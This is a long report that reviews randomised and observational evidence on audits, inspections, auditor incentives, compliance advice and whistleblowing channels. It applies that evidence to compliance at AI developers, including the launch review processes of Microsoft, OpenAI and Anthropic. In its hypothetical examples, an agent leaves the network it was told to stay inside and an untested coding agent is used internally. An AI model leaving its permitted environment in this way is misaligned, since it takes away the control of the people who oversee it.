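Extra inspections did much less to reduce factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which could not visit plants as often as the rules required. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that supports such trials, a lottery assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three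 quarters, for an average of about three a year. They were inspected more than twice as often as the other 479 plants.

Compliance rose only slightly. An earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reported that the extra visits led to more citations for breaking the standards. But the regulator did not find additional extreme polluters or impose more of the costly penalties, so the plants had little more to fear than before.

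The researchers blame poor targeting. The extra visits were assigned at random, so many went to plants that were not badly over the limit. When the regulator chooses which plants to visit, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a visit the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a simulation and is less certain than the experimental result. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have improved its choices further.

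Results from the United States are consistent with this. A later trial by Levine, Toffel and Johnson covered a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that an inspection prevented about 9% of serious injuries over five years, and that a better rule for choosing workplaces could have prevented about twice as many.

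A compliance officer at an AI developer faces the same choice when she decides which logs to read. She will probably find more breaches by starting with agents that have many permissions and launches that ran late than by sampling at random. Some random checks are still worth keeping, because otherwise she would only find breaches where she already suspected them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

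While the inspection trial was running, the same four researchers tested a different reform with the same regulator. Since 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they chose and paid. Everyone involved told the researchers that these reports were unreliable, even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the pollution readings.

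Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, split 473 plants by lottery and changed four things for about half of them:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
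- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely. Some auditors worked under both arrangements in the same year and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more scrupulous people.

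Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. That fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which gave plants only slightly over it less reason to worry about an honest report.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered. They argue that each depends on the others. An auditor the plant did not choose could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings. Rechecking alone would do little if lenient auditors still got more customers. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

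The Gujarat trial is the most useful of these for third-party compliance review of AI developers, and it suggests a weakness in the Illinois law. That law limits auditors' financial ties, but the developer still hires the auditor. Gujarat's old rules had safeguards too, and they failed because an auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client. A developer that wanted a believable audit could let someone else choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance and pay a second firm to repeat a sample of the tests. Even without these changes, AI audits might go better than the Gujarat ones, because the auditors have reputations to protect and a poor audit is easier to notice when there are few clients. But having few clients also gives auditors more reason to fear losing one.

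A product lead who picks the compliance officer for her launch review has the same power as a plant owner who picks his auditor. Assigning reviewers by rota costs nothing. Repeating one in five of the hypothetical company's thirty yearly reviews in full would take 36 person-weeks, about a sixth of the team's time. Gujarat's rechecks took much less work because the colleges repeated only the pollution readings, not the whole audit. A developer could likewise rerun one safety test from each selected launch.

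### Records that the taxpayer does not write

The village audits in Java and the extra factory inspections in Gujarat both raised the chance of a check, but only the audits changed behaviour much. This is partly because the chance of an audit rose from 4% to certainty in Java, while inspections in Gujarat became only somewhat less rare. The villages also knew in advance that the auditors were coming and that their neighbours would hear the result. In Gujarat, the regulator had false information about many of the plants it supervised, as the auditor reform showed.

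A Danish tax experiment shows how much third-party reporting can limit evasion. Danish employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, and taxpayers report the rest themselves. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat* (working paper; final version 2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues drew a sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the others. The audits found an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that people reported themselves. Because third parties report 95% of income, Danes evade tax on only about 2% of their income overall.

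The researchers conclude that most of the taxpayers complied because they had little chance to cheat, not because they were unusually honest. People were not randomly assigned to the two types of income, and self-employed people differ from salaried ones. But the gap between 0.3% and 37% is very large for those differences to explain, especially as many people have both types of income.

The following year, the tax authority sent letters to randomly selected people in both groups, warning them of a possible audit. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, announcing a high chance of a future audit brought in substantial extra revenue because people thought they were more likely to get caught. The threat worked in Denmark as it did in Java, but it could affect only the small part of income on which people could still evade tax.

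At an AI developer, the equivalent of self-reported income is what the product team writes on the review form. If the form asks whether anyone has used the model internally, a team under pressure may answer no, or may not know. The computing cluster records every job that ran, without relying on the product team. A reviewer who compared the form with that record would have found the untested coding agent in week 8 of the invented launch, without having to distrust anyone. Such records can both prevent and detect breaches, but they show which systems an agent reached, not whether a tester judged a borderline result fairly. Somebody also has to make sure that the people under review can't edit the logs.

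### How staff react to control

Staff may resent being checked and do worse work. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this in a company that raised money by telephone. Callers earned more for each donation they reported, so some claimed donations that nobody had promised. The company phoned a sample of the supposed donors to check. In the experiment, it varied how many of the false claims it told callers about, which changed how closely they thought it was watching.

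A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when checking seemed to fall, as Becker's theory predicts, but many others did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more were more likely to feel that the company treated them badly. The experiment does not show that resentment caused the cheating, because the researchers did not assign people to good and bad treatment. The results suggest that monitoring deterred only part of the staff, and that the rest followed the rules for other reasons.

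*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) found that control could weaken people's other reasons for behaving well. In a laboratory game, one student chose how many of 120 points to give to another, who received double that number. The recipient could first either trust the giver to choose freely or impose a small minimum. Most givers gave less under a minimum than they would have given freely, and many said they took it as a sign of distrust. Recipients who imposed a low minimum often received less than they would have without one.

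Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, ran the game several more times and found the same resentment, but with a smaller effect. They concluded that the loss of goodwill was generally too small to cancel the benefit of control.

The game measures generosity, but a compliance team mostly needs people to meet a minimum standard. If software makes it impossible to copy model weights to a laptop, an engineer's resentment doesn't weaken the control. A bad reaction to being controlled matters more where the company depends on voluntary effort, especially staff reports. An engineer who feels spied on may still obey the access rules but stop reporting the odd things she notices. Neither experiment tested for this, and it may be the most harmful reaction for an AI developer.

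### Honesty statements, moral reminders and training

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people who signed an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, seemed to cheat less than people who signed at the bottom. The evidence included a field experiment in which a car insurer's customers reported how far they had driven. A well-timed reminder like this would cost almost nothing and the idea sounded plausible, and governments and companies took an interest.

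The 2012 finding that signing a form at the beginning rather than the end reduces dishonesty did not replicate. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a group that included the original authors, repeated the test with over 1,200 people and found no effect. In 2021, outside researchers showed that the insurance data in the 2012 paper were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper.

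In a related experiment from 2008, students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a paid puzzle than students who had recalled ten books. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated repeats of the experiment in more than twenty laboratories, and recalling the commandments did not reduce cheating.

Some honesty oaths can help. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised honest reporting, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor members of the public were good at predicting which oaths would work best. The players were online volunteers who swore the oath minutes before the game, and nobody knows whether an oath still works after someone has signed it on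 many launch forms. A developer might as well include a specific promise on its forms, but it should not reduce any checks because of it.

Randomised trials are rare for compliance training and even rarer for compliance advice. Courses are easy to randomise, since a company could train half its staff six months after the rest. But evaluations usually measure only quiz results, and breaches are hard to count.

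The best trials concern fake emails that trick staff into giving away passwords, because a company can send harmless ones and count the clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a large health organisation for eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). Staff who had recently taken the yearly security course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Those given a short lesson when they clicked on a fake link fell for later emails only slightly less often than untrained colleagues. Most people spent very little time on the lesson.

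This is a hard test for training, since the staff already knew in general not to click on suspicious links and the emails were designed to fool them. A course may do more for an engineer who has never heard of the rule. But yearly courses that staff rush through are a large part of what many companies call prevention, and the one big trial of them had discouraging results. That result isn't evidence against having a compliance officer sit in on design meetings, but nobody seems to have tested this in a randomised trial, so the case for it rests on weaker evidence.

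### What carries over to an AI developer

The hypothetical company has five compliance officers and perhaps a few hundred engineers who are hard to replace. In some ways a group that small is more like a Javanese village than a tax system, because people know each other. Hearing an audit finding read out in front of colleagues would hurt, so modest sanctions might be more effective than they would be in a large bank. But checking is also more awkward, because an officer who reports a colleague may need that colleague's help the next day. The Gujarat audit reform, which removed plants' influence over their auditors, addresses that problem more directly than extra inspections do.

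AI developers differ from the settings of these trials more in the stakes than in the social setting. A road that loses a fifth of its gravel is thinner, but a developer that loses even one copy of its model weights to thieves has failed completely. The trials report averages, and an average reduction of 9% or 30% is valuable when breaches are frequent and each does limited harm. For a breach that must not happen even once, the relevant result is the Danish one, where cheating nearly disappeared because the system gave people so little opportunity to cheat. Technical controls also aim to limit the opportunity for breaches.

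Many breaches at a developer would be honest mistakes, such as a forgotten test or a password shared in a hurry. Olken checked whether the audits had led villages to use more skilled builders by looking at cheap aspects of quality, such as how well the builders had compacted the road, and found no improvement. The threat of an audit made people steal less but did not make them better at building roads. The Californian inspections did reduce accidents, so a check can help with mistakes if it happens while they can still be fixed and the checker explains what is wrong.

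None of these trials measured the detection lag, so *T* in the earlier formula has no experimental support, even though the main benefit of faster log reading is to shorten it.

A developer is likely to have too few launches to run its own trial of a new kind of review. Suppose that 20% of launches involve a breach and the new review would reduce this to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 610 launches with the new review and 610 without. At thirty launches a year, that would take about forty years. The company could instead randomise checks on access requests and agent runs, which happen thousands of times a week at a large developer. It could also plant harmless breaches, as the health organisation did with its fake emails, and record which reviewers and monitors catch them and how quickly.

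## Observational studies of inspections, advice and compliance programmes

Researchers have run many randomised trials of audits and inspections but hardly any of compliance advice. The evidence on advice comes mostly from workplaces that asked for it, which Washington State has studied almost every year since 2002. The state's Department of Labor and Industries sends inspectors, who can cite and penalise employers for breaking safety rules, and consultants, who usually come at the employer's request and impose no penalties. The department also has the workers' compensation records, so its researchers can track injuries after each kind of visit.

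An inspector who finds an unguarded saw records a violation, while a consultant who finds the same saw explains how to guard the blade. The comparison is therefore between help and enforcement, which isn't quite the same as comparing action before a breach with action after it. It is still the closest available guide to how a compliance team should divide its time between advising colleagues and investigating them.

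### Inspections and consultations in Washington State

Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003) published an early version of the comparison in *Workplace health and safety regulations*. In the latest version, *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, Foley (2025) measured how the rate of compensation claims changed from the year of a visit to the year after, adjusting for the business's size and earlier claims. He separated fixed-site workplaces from those in industries such as construction and transport, where the work moves around.

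| Change in claims rate in the following year | Fixed site, 2019–2023 | Non-fixed site, 2019–2023 | Fixed site, 1999–2022 | Non-fixed site, 1999–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% | −2.8% | −3.1% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% | −15.2% | −9.4% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% | −12.6% | +1.0% |

At fixed sites, claims fell about as much after a consultation as after an inspection. In non-fixed industries, such as construction and transport, claims fell somewhat after inspections and rose after consultations. But the consultation figures are based on very few visits. Of the 17,999 businesses in the latest annual comparison, 415 had only an inspection, 89 had only a consultation and 12 had both. In non-fixed industries there were 42 consultations, and Foley warns against relying on any single year.

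Earlier results were less favourable to advice. *Impact of enforcement inspections and consultation visits on claims rates* (2007), which covered 2002 to 2005, found that claims fell by 15.9% at inspected fixed sites and rose by 0.4% at unvisited ones. Consultations made no statistically significant difference. Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, pooled visits from 1999 to 2008. Inspected workplaces had a 4% larger fall in claims for lost working time than uninspected ones. The researchers wrote only that similar results "may also exist" for consultations, but they found that both kinds of visit were associated with substantially lower claims costs.

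The pooled 4% is much smaller than the recent figures, and nobody has fully explained why. Claims rates in the state have roughly halved since 1997, so part of any fall after a visit would have happened without the visit. Foley also reports that the fall after inspections at fixed sites grew from an average of 11.2% in 1999–2008 to 18.4% since 2011, and the fall after consultations grew from 4.9% to 18.9%. Even the larger figures are well below the 37.5% reduction that better monitoring had to achieve in the earlier example, although that example concerned breaches and these figures concern injuries.

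Citations seem to make inspections more effective. Over the latest five years, claims at fixed sites fell by 24.7% after inspections that led to a citation and by 15.5% after those that did not. In the pooled study, citations were associated with a 20% decline in injuries other than muscle and joint disorders, relative to uninspected workplaces. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause muscle and joint disorders, so inspectors have less reason to look for them. The effect was stronger for injuries the rules do cover, which suggests that the inspections did reduce injuries.

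### Why volunteers distort the comparison

Employers who ask for a consultation differ from those who don't. Some may care more about safety than their competitors and would have bought better safety guards without any advice, in which case the consultation gets credit for improvements they would have made anyway. Others may already run safe workplaces with little left to improve, so the consultation will look useless. Others might call because they are about to start more dangerous work. Injuries could then rise even after a good consultation, and this may be part of what happened in construction.

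Another problem is that employers may seek advice after an unusually bad year. A factory that usually has four injuries a year might call a consultant after a year with eight. If injuries return to four the next year, they will have halved even if the advice had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Gray and Mendeloff note in *Do Variations in State Consultation Programs Affect Construction Fatality Rates?* that their earlier study of manufacturers in the late 1990s could not rule it out as the whole explanation for the fall in injuries after consultations.

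Inspections have the same problem, possibly worse. The firms that Washington targets for inspection have claims rates about 2.5 times the state average, according to an issue briefing by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation. Other inspections follow a complaint or an injury that put someone in hospital. Such an injury can raise the claims rate in the year of the visit, so the rate would tend to fall the next year even if the inspector did nothing. Foley's adjustment for the two years before the visit accounts for firms that are always dangerous, but not for a single bad year that triggers the visit.

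The researchers also had to leave out most visits. They needed firms with one location, stable employment and no visits in the two preceding years, because otherwise they could not tell which visit or workplace a change in claims belonged to. This excludes large companies with many sites. The Washington State Department of Labor and Industries estimates in *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities* that the researchers can evaluate about 15% of its visits.

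Assigning advice at random avoids the bias that arises when firms volunteer for it. Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues ran such a trial with manufacturers in Ontario, and Gray and Mendeloff report that the consultations had no effect. In a doctoral dissertation, Read (2017) followed 9,842 US workplaces that received consultations in several years and found that their rate of recordable injuries fell by 35.8%, more than in a national sample. But employers who repeatedly invite consultants are probably unusually keen on safety, so the Ontario result deserves more weight, though the firms in that trial hadn't asked for the advice and may have been less inclined to follow it.

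An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with its own records. If product teams that consult the compliance officer early have fewer breaches, this may only mean that careful teams are more likely to ask for advice. The company would learn more by offering early advice to teams in random order and comparing teams that had received it with teams still waiting, even if it took years to observe enough launches.

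### States that give more advice

Gray and Mendeloff compared whole states, which avoided comparing firms that volunteer for consultations with firms that don't. Each US state runs a free consultation programme, but some visit far more building sites than others. Using data on 50 states from 1992 to 2016, the researchers tested whether states with more consultations per construction worker had fewer construction deaths, taking account of inspections, wages, union membership and other differences.

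States with more consultation had fewer deaths. The relationship was statistically significant in the 21 states that run their own safety enforcement. In the 29 where the federal government does it, the estimate was in the same direction but could be due to chance. In the 21 states, a typical level of consultation was associated with an estimated 15% lower death rate. In 19 of them, that would have meant about 39 fewer deaths in 2016, for $32.3 million of spending. Neither inspection rates nor the size of penalties was clearly connected with deaths, which is the opposite of what the Washington studies would suggest.

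A 15% reduction looks too large for the visits alone to explain. Gray and Mendeloff estimate that consultants visit only 2% to 3% of US construction projects a year. The 21 states had 43% of the workers but 72% of the visits, which suggests that consultants there reached roughly one project in twenty. Even if each visit prevented every death on its project, deaths would fall by only about 5%, unless consultants went to especially dangerous sites. Firms may take what they learn to their other sites, but states that pay for a lot of advice may have safer construction for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

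The study is more useful for showing how advice can go wrong. Employers may restrict a consultation to certain topics, and about half do. Consultants found an average of 3.3 serious hazards on full visits and 2.2 on limited ones. Similarly, a product lead who invites a compliance officer to look only at customer data could, intentionally or not, keep her from examining the test schedule.

Long waits were also a problem. The median across the states was 26 days in 2019, but construction firms in the ten slowest states waited 101 to 238 days on average. In the invented twelve-week launch, an officer who took 101 days to answer a question from week 2 would reply about a month after the release. A five-person team that offers advice to everyone has to answer within days, or engineers will stop asking.

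### What the systematic reviews found

In a systematic review, researchers search for every relevant study and assess what they find by a fixed method. For *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) selected 43 studies from 11,947 search results. The Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa works, summarised their findings before publication. The team found strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. In a later summary, AWCBC, which represents Canada's workers' compensation boards, described the evidence that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries as strong too.

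The team found no evidence that consultations reduce injuries. Tompa wanted more research before concluding that they don't work, because the programmes studied may have been too limited. Foley co-wrote the review, so it isn't wholly independent support for the Washington results. Its findings also don't fully match those results, since claims at Washington's fixed sites fell by 15.5% even after inspections without a citation.

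The review found moderate evidence that the first inspection has the largest effect on compliance and that later ones have much less. If that holds inside a company, an officer with twenty spare weeks should check the teams that have never been checked before returning to familiar ones. This is another reason to include some teams at random.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) added newer research. Across the twelve studies it combined, inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injuries than others (95% confidence interval 3% to 43%). In the two newest studies alone, the risk was 11% lower. Results varied so much between studies that the average means little, and almost all the research was observational. An earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational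 diseases and injuries*, had rated the evidence as low to very low quality.

Schubert and colleagues report that, after inspections, repeat violations became less frequent at companies with at least 250 employees but more frequent at those with up to 20. They also report that companies caught breaking the rules in one US state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states. Similarly, audits in the Javanese villages moved some misconduct into hiring. A developer that starts reading the logs of its main computing cluster should therefore include smaller clusters and outside cloud accounts from the beginning.

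Safety inspections may also work better when combined with advice. Schubert and colleagues cite two studies in which inspectors followed a workplace visit with a consultation session for managers. More workplaces adopted safety measures after this combination than after an inspection alone. Managers learned from the inspector that a problem existed and from the consultation what to do about it.

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion about corporate crime more widely in *What Works?* They combined studies of laws, punishments, non-punitive action by regulators, and programmes that used several of these together. The combined programmes had a significant deterrent effect on both individuals and companies, while the evidence for most measures used alone was weak or inconsistent. A result for a combination can't show which part caused the effect, as with the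 package of reforms to Gujarat's auditors. Regulators may also reserve their most elaborate programmes for problems they have the money and political support to solve.

Researchers have studied inspections more than advice or training. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of research in rich countries, lists 21 studies of inspections, 12 of information, guidance and consulting, and only two of training. Advice looks weaker than enforcement partly because fewer people have studied it, so "no evidence of an effect" does not mean that compliance officers achieve nothing by attending design meetings.

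### Studies of whole compliance programmes

Compliance programmes operate inside a company, unlike inspectors and consultants, who come from outside. Researchers have mostly studied these programmes by surveying the people who run them or work under them. The three best-known surveys disagree, partly because they measured different outcomes.

McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, asked large US companies about their ethics codes, training and other parts of their compliance programmes. They compared the answers with official records of workplace safety violations, the most objective outcome used in these studies. Companies with more extensive programmes did not have fewer violations. The researchers found some support for the suspicion that companies use these programmes for show.

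The result has other possible explanations. A company may set up a programme in response to violations, in which case the data would show the two together. An ethics code about bribery and conflicts of interest may have no effect on safety violations such as a missing machine guard. And official records contain only the violations that inspectors found. The result still gives reason to doubt that an AI developer can be judged by the length of its safety framework or the number of courses its staff have completed.

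Parker and Nielsen (2009), in *Corporate Compliance Systems*, surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about how they complied with competition and consumer law. Businesses with more formal compliance systems reported managing compliance better in practice, but management's commitment and the resources it provided appeared to matter as much as the formal system. The businesses reported both their systems and their behaviour, so managers who exaggerated both to make a good impression could have created an apparent link between them.

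Employees have less reason than managers to describe a compliance programme too favourably. *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (Treviño, Weaver and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of more than 10,000 employees at six large US companies. The survey asked how much unethical or illegal conduct they had seen, whether staff sought advice and would report a violation, and what they thought the company's programme was for.

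Staff who thought the programme was mainly about shared values gave the most favourable answers. Those who thought it was meant to catch and punish violations gave somewhat less favourable answers, but still more favourable than those of staff who saw neither aim. Staff who believed the programme existed to protect top management from blame gave the least favourable answers. Whether the company followed up concerns and acted consistently seemed to matter more than whether it had a code or a hotline.

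These outcomes are self-reported too. An employee who likes her employer may both describe its values warmly and overlook her colleagues' breaches. The survey can't show that changing a programme's purpose would reduce breaches. It does suggest how strict detection and good relations with staff could coexist, because a company can punish violations and still persuade people that it cares about the rules for their own sake. This will be hard if it disciplines an engineer for sharing a password but excuses an executive who released an untested model.

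### What internal reports and hotlines reveal

Directors often see the number of reports made through a company's reporting channel. A rise in that number is not necessarily bad news. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, used over a million reports from the customers of a large hotline provider and linked them to later lawsuits against those companies.

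An increase of one standard deviation in the use of a company's internal reporting system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and about 20% less paid in settlements. If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits and paid more in settlements. More likely, staff at the companies with few reports knew about problems and kept quiet, or took them to a lawyer or regulator instead.

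Reporting systems weren't assigned at random, and a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Lawsuits also measure only the wrongdoing that somebody outside the company discovered. The practical lesson for an AI developer is modest. After a quarter with no reports, the compliance team should check that people know about the channel and trust it. Rewarding managers for a low number of reports would be a mistake, because they could achieve it by discouraging people from reporting.

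For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with invented concerns, as an employee might. At about a fifth of them, he met an obstacle that would have hindered a real report. This kind of test is cheap and catches failures that policy documents would not reveal. A developer could send itself a few such reports each year, some at weekends, and record how long a competent person takes to answer. A later section covers whether AI developers' own channels work.

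Even a working reporting channel depends on someone noticing the breach and thinking it worth reporting. Olken's comment forms in Java brought in hundreds of complaints without reducing missing spending overall. At the invented company, an engineer who uses the coding agent in week 8 may not know that the framework required a hacking test first, in which case she can't report the breach. Advice and training may therefore make the channel more useful even if they prevent few breaches themselves.

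### Why figures on detected fraud can mislead

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases of staff stealing from or deceiving their employers. Compliance departments often cite its figures to support spending on detection. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, which covers 1,921 cases, 43% were detected through a tip, about three times as many as through internal audit. More than half of the tips came from employees. The median duration was twelve months and the median loss was $145,000, with larger losses in frauds that lasted longer.

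The link between duration and loss fits the formula in which a breach does further harm *r* for each day until the company finds it. Someone who steals a few thousand dollars a month will have taken far more after five years than after six months. For embezzlement, *r* is large relative to the immediate harm *H*, so finding it sooner prevents much of the loss. Theft of model weights is different because most of the damage is done once the copy leaves the company.

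The sample contains only detected frauds, so the percentages may not hold for all frauds. Suppose a company suffers 100 frauds. Tips from colleagues uncover 30, auditors find 20, and nobody finds the other 50. A survey of investigators could cover only the 50 detected cases, so it would show tips uncovering 60% of frauds when they had uncovered only 30%. The undetected half might be frauds that no colleague could see, and more hotlines would not reveal those.

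The twelve-month figure has the same weakness. It excludes frauds that are still running and those that ended unnoticed, and these probably include some of the longest. A company therefore can't conclude from the survey median that its own detection lag is about a year.

Comparisons between companies with and without a particular control are even less reliable. The ACFE finds smaller and shorter frauds at organisations that actively analyse their data. Such analysis may well stop frauds sooner, but it may also uncover many small frauds that the organisation used to miss, which would lower the median loss even if the large frauds were unchanged. Organisations that pay for data analysis are also likely to have better accountants, which could explain some of the difference.

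A developer could partly avoid these problems by planting harmless breaches in its own systems, because it would know how many there were to find.

### Failures that advice and detection can reach

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, studied past compliance failures in other industries for lessons about AI. In *Navigating AI Compliance* (2024), it divided these failures into three types. Institutional failures happen when leaders aren't committed to compliance, or fail to set policies or give people the authority to carry them out. Procedural failures happen when a company's procedures and training don't match its policies. Performance failures happen when an employee doesn't follow an established process, or an automated system doesn't work as intended.

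The late hacking test in the invented launch is a procedural failure, because the launch schedule didn't match the framework. The breach could have happened without anyone intending it, and punishing an engineer would not fix the schedule. Advice suits this failure because an officer can compare the framework with the schedule before anyone acts on it. An audit of past launches would also find the mismatch, though perhaps only after several models had gone through the same faulty process. The company should then correct the process as well as record the breach.

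Sharing the database password is a performance failure, and so is an agent's leaving the network it was told to stay inside. The rule was adequate, and the engineer may have known it. The phishing trials suggest that more advice would probably have done little for someone in a hurry, so the company has to rely on technical controls and monitoring. The evidence on inspections and targeted audits applies most directly to this kind of failure.

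If the executives know about the missing test and release the model anyway, the failure is institutional. Advice and log reading can't do much about it alone, because the compliance staff work for the people responsible. The surveys by McKendall and colleagues and by Treviño and colleagues point to the same weakness, since a company can have a formal programme that its staff believe protects management. Whoever finds the breach must be able to report it to someone the executives don't control, such as independent directors, an outside reviewer or a regulator.

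The types overlap. A performance failure that keeps happening often has a procedural cause, such as an access system so slow that engineers share passwords to meet their deadlines. The slow system may persist because leaders won't pay to fix it. An investigation that only identified the engineer would count as successful detection but leave the next breach just as likely. A compliance team therefore needs to spend some of its detection time finding out why each breach happened, and it needs enough influence over product plans to act on what it finds.

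## What is known about advice and review before release at AI developers

Most of the evidence on advice so far comes from safety consultants who visit factories and building sites. AI developers also advise product teams and review launches, and several publish how they do it. They publish much less about the results, so outsiders rely on company case studies and a few launches that made the news.

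### How Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic review a launch

Microsoft runs a large review programme and publishes figures on it. Staff must report any "sensitive use" to the company's Office of Responsible AI, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets priority for healthcare would qualify.

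Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, and can call on a wider panel of experts, according to the company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The team helps the product team identify risks and then issues requirements, which often go beyond the company's general standard. A council led by Microsoft's president and chief technology officer oversees the whole programme every quarter. The report describes who advises more clearly than who can refuse a launch or overrule a refusal.

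Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, out of just over 1,900 since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. In the same year, Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a more routine review, compared with about 1,300 in 2024.

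If each of those 2,500 reviews took six person-weeks, as at the hypothetical company, they would occupy about 326 people full time. Microsoft instead asks employees a few factual questions about each project, and software uses the answers to select the applicable requirements. A wrong answer could leave a risky project with requirements that are too light, and Microsoft has added quality checks on the process. Meta has also automated some of its risk reviews, which a later section covers.

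OpenAI has a separate review for a few severe risks, set out in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Before releasing a new frontier model, staff run automated tests and submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees from different parts of the company. A model that reaches the "High" level of capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

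For such a model, the group also receives a report on the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. It can recommend the launch or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards. In 2025 the group concluded that GPT-5's reasoning model had reached the High level, and outside testers attacked the safeguards as part of the review, according to a comparison of safety frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

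However, the group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may do so without consulting the group. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI made independent in 2024, receives briefings on the safety tests for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

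A chief executive who rejects the group's advice therefore doesn't break the framework. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company publishes to comply with California's SB 53, commits it to writing down why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A covered launch without this justification could break state law, though a weak justification might be enough to comply.

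OpenAI's process is also changing. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. The Preparedness team had compiled the safeguards report for GPT-5. If the summary is right, the advisory group now depends on different people for its evidence.

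At Anthropic, the reviewer, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided together with the chief executive whether a model could go ahead. This was the rule under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. The two had to take their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, before proceeding. The officer also received anonymous reports of breaches of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, so the reviewer was also one of the executives responsible for building the models.

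### Releases that review changed or held back

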